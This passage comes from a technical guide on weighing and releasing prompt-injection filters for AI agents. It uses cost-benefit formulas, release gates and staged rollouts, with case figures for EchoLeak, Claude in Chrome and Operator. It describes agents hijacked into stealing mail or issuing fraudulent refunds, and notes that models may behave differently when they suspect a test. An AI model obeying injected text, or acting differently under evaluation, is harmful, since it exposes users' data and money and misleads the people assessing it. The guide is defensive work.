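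EchoLeak shows that the classifier was not enough, but we can't tell from one successful attack how many ordinary attacks the classifier stopped. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot, far more effort than most attackers would make. The damage they could have done depended on what Copilot could read and where it could send data, and better recall in the classifier would not have changed either.

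A year later, Microsoft fixed another critical flaw in Copilot. The Next Web reports that the flaw could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a link. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, nobody had reported active exploitation.

### Limits on what a successful attack can do

The harm a team should expect from attacks is

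expected harm = number of attacks × attack success rate × average harm per success

A filter lowers the success rate of attacks, while limits on what the agent can do lower the harm per success. Suppose attackers target a support agent 1,000 times a year, 1% of attacks get past the filter and succeed, and each success yields a fraudulent refund of $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. A better filter that let a tenth as many attacks succeed would reduce this to $5,000. Keeping the original filter and limiting refunds to $50 per attack would reduce it to $500. If the filter stopped working and every attack succeeded, the loss would be $50,000 with the limit and $5 million without it.

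OpenAI gives the example of a company that expects people to mislead its human support staff sometimes, so it caps the refunds staff can give. The cap works even when nobody recognises an attack, so it limits the loss from attacks the detector missed, text the detector never received, and plain lies.

Narrow permissions apply the same principle to an agent's tools. David C says that, in the worst case, an attacker gets direct access to every tool the agent can use. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant that follows this rule can summarise a stranger's message, but it can't search the user's archive or send mail while doing so. This makes the assistant less useful, because the user has to authorise it separately to look up an old invoice and reply.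 OpenAI offers a milder restriction in its Atlas browser, where the agent can work without access to the user's logged-in accounts.

In a sandbox that contains only one project, a hijacked coding agent may ruin that project but can't touch the rest of the computer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, trusts such a sandbox much more than an AI-based filter because the sandbox's restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on a model's judgement. But a sandbox can't protect what the team puts inside it, so an agent that needs the live customer database can still delete records from it.

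Limits on outgoing traffic are most useful against data theft. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An email assistant can hardly avoid the first two, because its job is to read strangers' messages in a private inbox, so its developers have to control what it sends. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tries another way. This check can miss something, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a sandbox with no outside connection.

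Confirmation asks the user to approve serious actions, such as purchases. Its value depends on whether people read what they approve. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so frequent prompts probably made the testers less careful. Even the higher rate is poor, so a team should not rely on confirmation as its only limit. Showing the consequence, such as the exact information that will leave the account, may help because users can judge this more easily than a technical command.

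None of these limits helps much when the harm is in the answer itself. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes Stuckey on attackers who try to bias an agent's opinion while it helps someone shop. The agent needs no special permission to recommend the wrong product, and the user may then buy it willingly.

### Whether a partial filter is good enough

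OpenAI agrees with David C that prompt injection may never have a complete solution, calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C blames the way models mix instructions with data, while OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which also persist because attackers adapt. David C advises against using a language model where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, but OpenAI expects that finding and fixing attacks quickly can make them harder to carry out and substantially reduce the harm, even in a browser agent with broad powers.

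Willison (2025) sets a much higher standard. He answers people who often tell him that a 99% effective defence is worthwhile, because no security fix is perfect, by pointing to SQL injection, which parameterised queries stop completely when applied correctly. If a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores full protection. He argues that if these defences worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on SQL databases would be safe. A motivated attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through instead of choosing attacks at random.

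The weakness of this comparison is that general-purpose agents have no defence against prompt injection equivalent to parameterised queries. A team can only choose between a partial filter, a more limited product and no product. Willison is willing to accept that choice. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks against its browser extension from 23.6% to 11.2%. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". Willison found it hard to see how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, and thought it unreasonable to expect users to make good decisions about the risk.

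When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate had fallen to 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", but it also cited the improvements as a reason to expand the extension from a research preview to all subscribers on its Max plan. These statements are compatible if the product is useful enough to justify some risk, but an attack success rate alone can't establish that.

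A partial filter is easier to justify when the existing safeguard is worse. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. Replacing human approval with auto mode would have cut the number of missed dangerous commands from 910 to 116. The study tested single dangerous commands rather than attackers who adapt, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he is concerned about the 11% it missed. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection and prefers to keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach.

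Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If a service receives 100,000 attacks a year and 1% succeed, that is 1,000 successful attacks. A shop might accept 1,000 false refunds of $20, but few companies would accept 1,000 stolen mailboxes. A large reduction in the success rate can therefore justify releasing the shop's agent but not an assistant with unrestricted access to email.

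Because attackers can reuse a working attack, the damage also depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks it. Willison has doubts about filters but likes OpenAI's plan to watch its whole user base for new attack patterns, because this should leave attackers little time to exploit each one. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, which suggests that a team shouldn't count on a quick fix even when researchers report the flaw privately.

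## The decision to release

A filter that leaves some risk may still be worth releasing, depending on how much harm it prevents and how often it hinders users, compared with what the team would do without it.

### The choice of comparison

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it promised less risk than skipping all permission checks and fewer interruptions than manual approval. A poor filter could meet both standards, because almost any filter is safer than no checks and interrupts users less than a prompt before every command. To learn whether a filter is worth having, a team has to compare it with a single alternative on both harm and interruptions.

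Suppose an assistant handles a million tasks, of which 100 contain an attack, and the model obeys five of the attacks. A new filter would catch four of those five and interrupt 0.2% of harmless tasks. The table compares the filter with three alternatives, using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 0 |
| Previous filter | 2 | 1,000 |
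| New filter | 1 | 2,000 |
| User approves every serious action | 4 | 200,000 |

Compared with no filter, the new one prevents four successful attacks and causes 2,000 interruptions, or 500 for each attack prevented. Compared with the previous filter, it prevents only one more attack and causes 1,000 more interruptions. If a successful attack does as much harm as 700 interruptions, the new filter is better than none, but the team should keep the old one. The new filter prevents more attacks than user approval and causes fewer interruptions, because users in this example see a prompt in a fifth of all tasks and refuse only one harmful action in five.

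A fair comparison sets the filter against the best alternative the team could adopt, which may not be a filter. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since developers have to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxing may be little trouble for an agent that only edits local files, and once the agent is sandboxed, a filter would have less harm left to prevent. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" among the things to consider.

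### Harm beyond what the model resists

If the new filter also catches 80% of attacks overall, it flags 80 of the 100, but the model would have ignored 76 of those anyway, so the filter prevents four successful attacks. Reporting that it "stopped 80 attacks" would overstate its benefit twentyfold.

Choosing by overall recall can even lead to the wrong filter. One filter might catch 95 of 100 attacks but only one of the five that the model obeys, while another catches 40, including four of those five. The second prevents four times as much harm. This could easily happen if the first filter is good at spotting crude attacks that a modern model ignores. The recall to use in the decision is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter catches. Kale and Vishwanath measured this by testing detectors on attacks that had fooled the agent.

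This recall is harder to measure on a resistant model. If 5% of attacks succeed, a test with 1,000 attacks yields about 50 successes. A filter that catches 40 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be from about 66% to 90%. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeed 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, and at that rate the team would need about 25,000 attempts to collect 50 successes. The team could collect them on a weaker model instead, but attacks that work on a weaker model may be easier to detect.

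A filter also prevents less harm when the model itself resists attacks better. If the 100 attacks in the example succeeded as often as those in Anthropic's browser tests without filters, the same filter would cause about 79 interruptions per harm prevented with Claude Opus 4.8 and about 676 with Opus 5. Anthropic's attackers were professionals, so ordinary attacks would probably succeed less often against both models. A team that upgrades its model should repeat the calculation, and may be able to raise the threshold and interrupt fewer people.

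### Which unknown drives the answer

Let b be the base rate, m the share of attacks that the model obeys, r the filter's recall on those attacks and f its FPR, all counted per task. Let H be the average cost of a successful attack and C the cost of one interruption. For each task, the filter prevents bmr successful attacks on average and causes (1 − b)f needless interruptions. Since b is small, 1 − b is almost 1, and releasing the filter pays, compared with having none, if

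H / C > f / (bmr)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.002 / (0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.8), or 500. If an interruption takes one minute of a user's time, releasing the filter is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than the loss of about eight hours of work. An attack that copies a mailbox almost certainly does that much harm, unlike one that makes a summary rhyme.

The harm from an interruption depends on how the system responds to a flag. By default, the software described in OpenAI's *Quickstart* rejects a flagged tool call or its output but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting stops the run. A team that switches to that setting raises C and has to check whether the filter still prevents more harm than it causes.

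The table gives the number of interruptions per harm prevented for different values of recall and the base rate, with the other figures unchanged.

| Attacks per million tasks | Recall 40% | Recall 80% | Recall 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

Raising recall from 80% to 100% lowers the break-even point only from 500 to 400. A tenfold change in the base rate changes the break-even point tenfold, and a team that has never screened its traffic could easily misjudge the base rate by that much. The FPR has just as strong an effect, but the team can measure it before release. If attackers don't adapt, the base rate is therefore usually the unknown that determines whether to release the filter.

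A team can calculate the base rate of attacks at which the filter breaks even, instead of guessing the actual rate. If a successful attack costs $10,000 on average and an interruption costs $1, the filter in the example breaks even at five attacks per million tasks. The team then only has to judge whether attacks are more common than that. They may well be for an agent that reads the open web, but might not be for one that reads only invoices from a few known suppliers.

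Recall matters much more when attackers adapt. If adapted attacks cut recall to 1%, as they did for one detector in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the filter in the example would cause 40,000 interruptions per harm prevented. The team should do the calculation twice, with recall from a static test and from an adaptive one. If the filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only with the static test's recall, it is worth releasing only if most attackers will be unsophisticated.

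A team that has seen only a few incidents can also easily underestimate the average cost of an attack. If 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $20 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,000, but a team that has seen five incidents would probably put it at $20. A company that counts only its own losses will also undervalue the filter, because some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the assistant, such as those whose messages are in a stolen mailbox.

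### A written release gate

The calculation gives an average, which can hide a specific defect, such as a calendar tool that bypasses the filter. A release gate is a written list of conditions the filter must meet before it goes live. The team should set the limits before it sees the results, because an approaching launch date creates strong pressure to accept 0.3% as close enough to 0.2%.

The release gate below combines published practice with conditions that follow from the test results in earlier sections. The last column marks those conditions as synthesis. All the limits in the middle column are examples.

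| Condition | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on the product's own traffic | At most 12 false alarms in 10,000 harmless tasks | NIST asks for tests in conditions similar to deployment |
| Recall by attack family | At least 80% of the attacks that the model obeys, in every family | Researchers publish recall by family; the minimum is synthesis |
| Adaptive test | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with the filter's verdicts visible to the attacker | Developers publish such tests; making them a condition is synthesis |
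| Input channels | The filter logs a marked test document sent through every channel | Synthesis |
| Latency | A limit on the median and 95th percentile per check, and on the delay per task | OpenAI publishes times per check; the limit per task is synthesis |
| Failure of the filter | A written choice for each kind of action, tested by switching the detector off | Vendors publish the settings; the choice by action is synthesis |
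| Rollback | The engineer on duty can restore the previous version within 15 minutes | NIST asks for a way to deactivate a system and for assigned responsibilities; the time limit is synthesis |
| Residual risk | A named person outside the filter's development team accepts it in writing | Synthesis |

Twelve false alarms in 10,000 tasks is a rate of 0.12%, with a 95% upper bound just below the 0.2% in the example. Akinrele and Gowda found that even the ranking of detectors changes with the test data, so the tasks have to come from the product itself.

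The test of input channels should also cover what happens after the filter flags a message. OpenAI warns developers to add a user's message to the conversation history only after it passes the checks. Otherwise a blocked message stays in the history and the system sends it to the model again on every later turn, even though the filter's log would record a successful block.

Good results on one condition can't make up for failure on another. For example, a very low false positive rate doesn't reduce the risk from calendar entries that the filter never screens. If the filter fails a condition, the team may still be able to release it with a restriction, such as disconnecting the calendar tool until the filter covers it.

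The person who accepts the residual risk needs the authority to refuse, and should not be someone whose main goal is to ship the filter. NIST makes a similar point about assessments, which it wants to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. It also asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. A record for the invented filter, used in a support agent that can issue refunds, might read:

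*We expect about one successful attack per million tasks from the attack families we tested, if attackers do not adapt. In our adaptive test, attackers succeeded in 9 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. We cannot estimate how often such attackers will target us. The payment system limits each refund to $50, and the agent cannot write to new addresses. The head of payments, named below, accepts this risk until 1 March, or until we change the model, the threshold or the agent's tools.*

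Without the expiry conditions, the signature would also appear to cover later versions of the product that nobody has assessed.

### Latency

A filter delays every task it screens, not only those it flags. OpenAI publishes how long its filter takes with each of six detector models, along with recall at a 1% false positive rate on its synthetic test set.

| Model in the filter | Median time | 95th percentile | Recall at 1% FPR |
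|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 1.5 s | 2.6 s | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.9 s | 10.1 s | 99.6% |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of checks finish. In these results, GPT-5's recall is no higher than GPT-4.1's, and it takes more than twice as long. GPT-4.1 nano is a third of a second faster than the default but catches no attacks at this FPR. The difference between 98.6% and 99.8% recall is only six attacks out of 500, which is too few to justify a much slower or more expensive model without a larger test. These are older models, so a team that uses a newer one needs its own measurements.

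Delays add up over a task. OpenAI's filter runs before and after each tool call, so an agent that makes ten calls one after another waits for 20 checks. These take about 30 seconds in total at the default model's median latency, or about two minutes with GPT-5 mini. If the times are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 checks takes longer than the 95th percentile.

Delay may do more harm than false alarms. In the example with a million tasks, one 1.5-second check per task adds more than 400 hours of waiting, while the 2,000 needless interruptions, at a minute each, take 33 hours. Users probably mind a short wait less than an interruption of the same total length, and they may not notice the wait if the agent works unattended. But the break-even formula leaves out delay, so the team has to add it for a product whose users wait for the agent.

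Running the filter at the same time as the model can hide much of this delay. OpenAI's software has a stage for checks that finish before the model starts and another for checks that run in parallel with it. During a parallel check, the model is already processing the suspect text, so the system should hold back the model's answer and any actions until the check finishes.

### When the filter gives no verdict

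When the detector times out or its service is down, the system must either block the item or let it through unchecked, and vendors have chosen opposite defaults. OpenAI's software treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing and lets the request proceed, unless developers turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in the configuration could disable the filter while every item still appeared to pass. In one of Google Cloud's guardrail settings, an error in the underlying language model makes the guardrail block the item, unless the developer has chosen to let items through.

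If failures are random, blocking the affected tasks causes many interruptions and prevents few attacks. Suppose the filter in the example gives no verdict on 0.5% of tasks. Blocking them all causes about 5,000 interruptions, more than twice as many as false alarms do. Letting them through allows only 0.025 successful attacks on average, because attacks are rare and the model resists most of them. Blocking therefore causes 200,000 interruptions per successful attack prevented.

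The answer changes if an attacker can cause the failure or can tell when the service is down. A filter that lets items through when it fails then gives no protection against that attacker. Blocking does the same harm as before, but the attacks are no longer spread evenly over a million tasks, because the attacker can time them for the outage.

If one retry fails, a sensible compromise is to let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold payments, outgoing messages and deletions until the filter works again. Another option is to have a person approve actions. Anthropic's Claude Code does this by starting a session in manual mode if auto mode isn't available. This avoids both an unchecked agent and a complete stop, but it brings back the weaknesses of manual approval.

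### Official requirements on residual risk

NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations document the negative residual risks to end users and to those who acquire the system (MANAGE 1.4). It defines these as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, "unmitigated" could exclude a risk that a filter has reduced but not removed. A team should still include the attacks it expects to get past the filter, because the record would be useless here without them.

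MANAGE 1.4 covers only the documentation of residual risk and sets no limit on it. Under MAP 1.5, another item in NIST's framework, the organisation determines its own risk tolerance. Under MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, it demonstrates that the residual risk does not exceed that tolerance and that the system can fail safely. A company with a high tolerance could therefore follow the framework and still release a weak filter, as long as it recorded the decision honestly.

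The EU AI Act is binding, but its rule on residual risk covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires risk management measures after which the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(5) applies this test to each hazard and to the system overall, so a system with low overall risk still fails if the risk from one hazard is unacceptable. It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who makes the judgement.

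Article 9 is also narrower than the cost-benefit calculation because it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A fraudulent refund usually wouldn't count, but an injection in one applicant's CV might if it led a hiring system to reject other people unfairly. Article 9(5) calls for providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those they can't eliminate. For prompt injection, this seems to favour narrow permissions over relying on a filter alone, though the article mentions neither.

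Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds before it goes on the market. Setting thresholds before testing will therefore be a legal duty for these systems as well as good practice.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly after that.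 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

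## Staged rollout

A filter can meet every condition in its release gate and still fail in use, because real users will send things the team didn't think to test. In a staged rollout, the team exposes the filter to real use a little at a time, so that it can find defects while they affect few people. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and a trigger for going back. As with the release gate, the team should write both down in advance.

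The table gives an example for an email assistant whose filter had an FPR of 0.1% in tests. The limits are invented, and a team could merge some stages.

| Stage | What the team learns | Condition for the next stage | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | Whether the whole system withstands planted attacks and still finishes ordinary tasks | The system passes the adaptive test in the release gate | Any failed test sends the filter back to development |
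| Internal use | Which everyday work sets off the filter | Two weeks without an unexplained block | A channel that the filter doesn't screen, or a harmful action |
| Shadow mode | The FPR on real traffic, and whose items the filter flags | At most 130 false alarms in 100,000 harmless items | More than 200, or most of them in one group of users |
| Small share of users | What people and the agent do after a flag | Two weeks of interruptions close to the number forecast from shadow mode | Twice the forecast, or serious harm from a blocked task |
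| Opt-in | How the filter handles a wider range of tasks | An acceptable FPR in every large group of users, and a fresh adaptive test | A successful attack of a kind the filter should catch |
| Default | Rare failures, and how attackers respond to a bigger target | None, but monitoring continues | The same as for opt-in |

How a team rolls back a release depends on what went wrong and whether people were already using the agent without the filter. If they were, and false alarms double, the team can return the filter to shadow mode, and users keep whatever protection they had before. If the agent is new and was released only because the filter exists, shadow mode would leave it unprotected, so the team has to withdraw the agent or remove some of its permissions. The team also has to do this after a successful attack, because turning off the filter would let through the attacks it would have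 blocked.

### A simulated environment

A browser agent is hard to test on the live web because pages change between runs and the agent's mistakes can do real harm. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, from November 2026, describes a closed environment with thousands of simulated websites, including shops, recipe sites and social media feeds. Google built it to test auto browse, the mode in which an agent in Chrome visits sites and fills in forms for the user. A person describes what a user would do on a site, and a group of AI agents then designs, builds and checks the site. Every run starts from the same clean state, so a team can compare two versions of a safeguard on identical pages.

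Google put much of the work into hiding the test from the model, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Artificial web addresses and static or half-finished pages were enough to raise suspicion. Google therefore lets the agent visit a site's real address, intercepts the request inside a sandbox and returns the simulated page. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that engineers at first used part of the page's address to specify which injection to plant, and that models often noticed. Engineers now send that information separately, so the address looks normal. In a filter test, a suspicious model may resist injections it would otherwise follow, which would make the attack success rate look too low.

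A security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand. Google's automated pipeline raises that to more than 1,000 variants per engineer, according to Mediasat. These variants are very useful for checking whether a change has weakened the filter, but a thousand variants of thirty attacks may reveal little more about an unfamiliar technique than the original thirty would. Simulated harmless pages are also a poor basis for estimating the false positive rate, for the same reason that thresholds set on curated prompts failed on real ones.

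### Internal use

Employees can use the agent for their real work and explain what went wrong, giving details that a log doesn't contain. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that, before the browser pilot, Anthropic's staff used early versions of the extension to manage calendars, draft email replies and file expense reports.

People at a software company are an unusual sample, though. They read about security and write prompts for AI systems, and Shire and Kim's detectors flagged this kind of harmless text most. They may also share a language and a set of tools. The FPR in this stage could therefore be well above or below the rate for customers, so it makes more sense to let the filter leave this stage once the team has explained every block than to require a particular rate.

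### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the filter runs on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Some commercial filters include this mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" setting that reports what the filter found but takes no action, so customers can try different filter strengths without affecting their users.

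*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows how quickly a staged rollout can expose a false alarm. It describes a monitor for an AI agent that looks for signs of fabricated content rather than injections, but the rollout problem is the same. On the monitor's first run in production, one rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeat. If the monitor had been enforcing its verdicts, that false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day and then began a 26-day trial, which produced no flags.

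The offline test had only four harmless cases, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. Even if the 26 days without an alarm were independent, they would still be compatible with a false alarm on about one day in nine. They also don't show whether the monitor can catch what it is meant to catch, because a monitor that never flags anything would have produced the same result.

The number of interruptions predicted from shadow mode can also be wrong. AWS warns that its web firewall, which screens requests to websites, generally records more matches in log-only mode than in production, because later rules still inspect requests that the firewall would have blocked. Shadow mode can overcount for an action filter too, because an agent whose action would have been blocked carries on and may propose more actions that the filter flags. It can also undercount, because an agent that is actually blocked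 may try several other routes and set off the filter each time. If the filter runs in the background, nobody experiences the delay it will cause in production.

AWS's advice on leaving log-only mode carries over fairly well to injection filters. AWS tells customers to study the matches, make exceptions for legitimate traffic, and then switch on blocking for one rule at a time, starting with the rule that has the fewest matches and the lowest risk of false alarms. It also advises them to watch each rule for 24 to 72 hours, return it to log-only mode if it blocks legitimate requests, and keep watching for at least two weeks after the last change. A team could similarly switch on blocking for one channel at a time, perhaps calendar invitations before email.

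Exceptions are riskier for an injection filter than for a firewall. Suppose the filter keeps flagging a company's internal newsletter, so the team exempts it. Anyone who can get a paragraph into the newsletter can then send unfiltered text to every assistant that reads it. Exempting the exact passage that caused the false alarm is safer than exempting its source.

### Recall in live traffic

Suppose the filter screens 100,000 harmless items. The team should expect about 100 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1% and about 200 at 0.2%. If the items are independent, chance typically moves a count of 100 by about 10 in either direction, so it would almost never produce a count of 200. When attacks are this rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the team can estimate the FPR from the number of flags alone. Someone should still read the flags, because a sudden doubling could come from a wave of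 attacks or from one newsletter sent to thousands of people.

The same traffic is almost useless for measuring recall. If one item in a million is an attack, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 items contain none. Even a filter that catches nothing would therefore usually finish the pilot without missing an attack, so a pilot with no missed attacks barely helps the team distinguish it from a perfect filter. The team would need about 50 million items to see 50 attacks, and it would still have to find the missed ones among the items that the filter didn't flag.

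A pilot with no reported attacks is also weak evidence that a larger release will be safe. Suppose 1,000 people run 20 sessions each and nobody reports a successful attack. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3 in 20,000 sessions. If a million people then run 20 sessions each, that rate would produce 3,000 successful attacks. Even this bound is optimistic, because users may never find out that someone copied their mailbox, and attackers have much more reason to target a product with a million users than one with 1,000.

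A team can use test accounts to plant harmless test attacks in live channels. This shows whether the filter is connected and still catches known attacks under production conditions. But the planted attacks come from the team, so recall on them has the same limits as in any static test.

Live traffic can supply new training examples. Anthropic argued that internal tests can't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice, and it planned to train its classifiers on attacks found in the pilot. Even one real attack of an unfamiliar kind is useful for training, though estimating recall requires far more.

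### From a small share of users to the default

When the filter starts to act on its verdicts, the team should apply it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and keep each user in the same group. If the team chose items at random instead, the filter would screen some steps of a task and skip others, and the team couldn't tell how the filter had affected the task.

At this stage, the average completion rate is a poor measure of the harm from false positives. Suppose an assistant handles a million tasks a day, 90% of which succeed, and the filter is on for 1% of users. In a week it screens 70,000 tasks, and at an FPR of 0.1% it wrongly interrupts about 70. If all 70 would otherwise have succeeded and now fail, the completion rate for those users falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is about the size of its ordinary random variation. The team will learn much more by reviewing the 70 tasks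 individually to see whether the agent found another way, the user repeated the request, or the user gave up.

An opt-in release brings in more people and more kinds of work, so the team should check false alarm rates separately for different groups, such as people who work in different languages. Volunteers are probably more patient with interruptions than other users and more aware of the risks, so a low number of complaints may not mean approval.

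Once the filter is on by default, its risks extend to people who never chose it and may not know it exists. When the filter replaces human approval, those people also stop checking actions they used to check. This applies to Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic moved from opt-in to default.

### Limits on sites, permissions and autonomy

Releasing to only 1% of users cuts the expected number of successful attacks to about a hundredth, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each victim. If 1,000 pilot users give an agent full access to their email, one attack that works repeatedly could expose all 1,000 mailboxes. A rollout can limit the damage to each user by restricting which sites the agent visits, what it may do there and how long it works unsupervised.

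OpenAI used nearly all of these limits when it released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it at first. The agent asked users to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and it took no screenshots while they typed. It also asked for approval before significant actions such as sending an email or submitting an order.

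Those approvals depended on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, including bank transactions, and it refused 94% of such tasks in a synthetic test. A separate monitor could pause the task if it detected a possible injection on the screen.

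"Watch Mode" required users to supervise Operator on sensitive sites, such as email services. Operator stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. This safeguard relied on the user, rather than the model, to notice an attack, and a user can keep a page open without reading it.

OpenAI gave a good reason for releasing Operator to few users at first. Its outside red-teamers had sometimes used mock websites and emails to avoid real harm, so their findings might not include the worst that could happen. OpenAI was much vaguer about when it would expand access. It said it would offer Operator to other plans once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale", a condition that outsiders cannot check.

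In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator but kept Watch Mode, confirmations, refusals and the monitor. OpenAI (2025) reports that the new model was susceptible to 20% of the injections in a test, compared with 23% for the old model. The test has 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario and could easily be noise. Keeping the other safeguards was sensible because a team that changes the model and relaxes supervision at the same time can't tell which change caused a new problem.

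The limits may take several attempts to get right. Google designed Chrome's agent to keep two lists for each task, one of sites it may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the first version tracked only the second list, and that it is hard to find the right balance before seeing how the limits affect users' tasks.

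A team also learns little from a pilot about actions the pilot doesn't allow. If Operator makes few mistakes on email while a person is watching, the team still doesn't know how it would do alone. If an agent can't open banking sites, the pilot can't show how often the filter would raise false alarms on them. Lifting a restriction is therefore a new stage, even if the number of users stays the same.

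### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, went through most of these steps in public. The table gives the attack success rates that Anthropic reported at each point with safeguards in place.

| Date | Who had access | Change in what the agent could do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Financial, adult and piracy sites blocked | 11.2% |
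| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks and work across several tabs, added since the pilot began | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Connection to Claude Code; company administrators can restrict sites | No new figure |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe | 0% to 0.3% with newer models, on a harder test |

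For the pilot, Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or especially sensitive. Users could withdraw the agent's access to any site, and the agent asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. In a test of 123 cases across 29 attack scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

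These tests used an experimental autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend (Willison, 2025). The agent asks for approval less often in this mode, so pilot users who kept the default settings had some protection that the figure doesn't reflect. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 18% even if the 123 cases were independent.

The 1.4% attack success rate in November came from a different test, with an adaptive attacker, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.2%. Anthropic also ran older configurations on the November test, which allows a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards. Replacing only the safeguards lowered this to 2.0%, while replacing only the model, with Opus 4.5, lowered it to 7.6%. Most of the progress during the pilot came from the safeguards.

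That progress looks much less secure on a later test. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack succeeded against three newer models on the original test, even without probes or classifiers, so Anthropic replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 failed against 16.7% of the attacks that reached it, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. Anthropic had extended access to all Max subscribers partly because of the 1.4% result, but those safeguards would have made almost no difference against better attackers. If a team makes an attack success rate a condition for the next stage, it should also check that the test is still hard enough to find weaknesses.

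Every paid plan already had access before the general release, which mainly gave the agent more autonomy. The agent can now act without asking if a classifier finds the action safe and consistent with the user's request. The 0.3% in the table is for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic rated all the scenarios in which those attacks succeeded as low severity.

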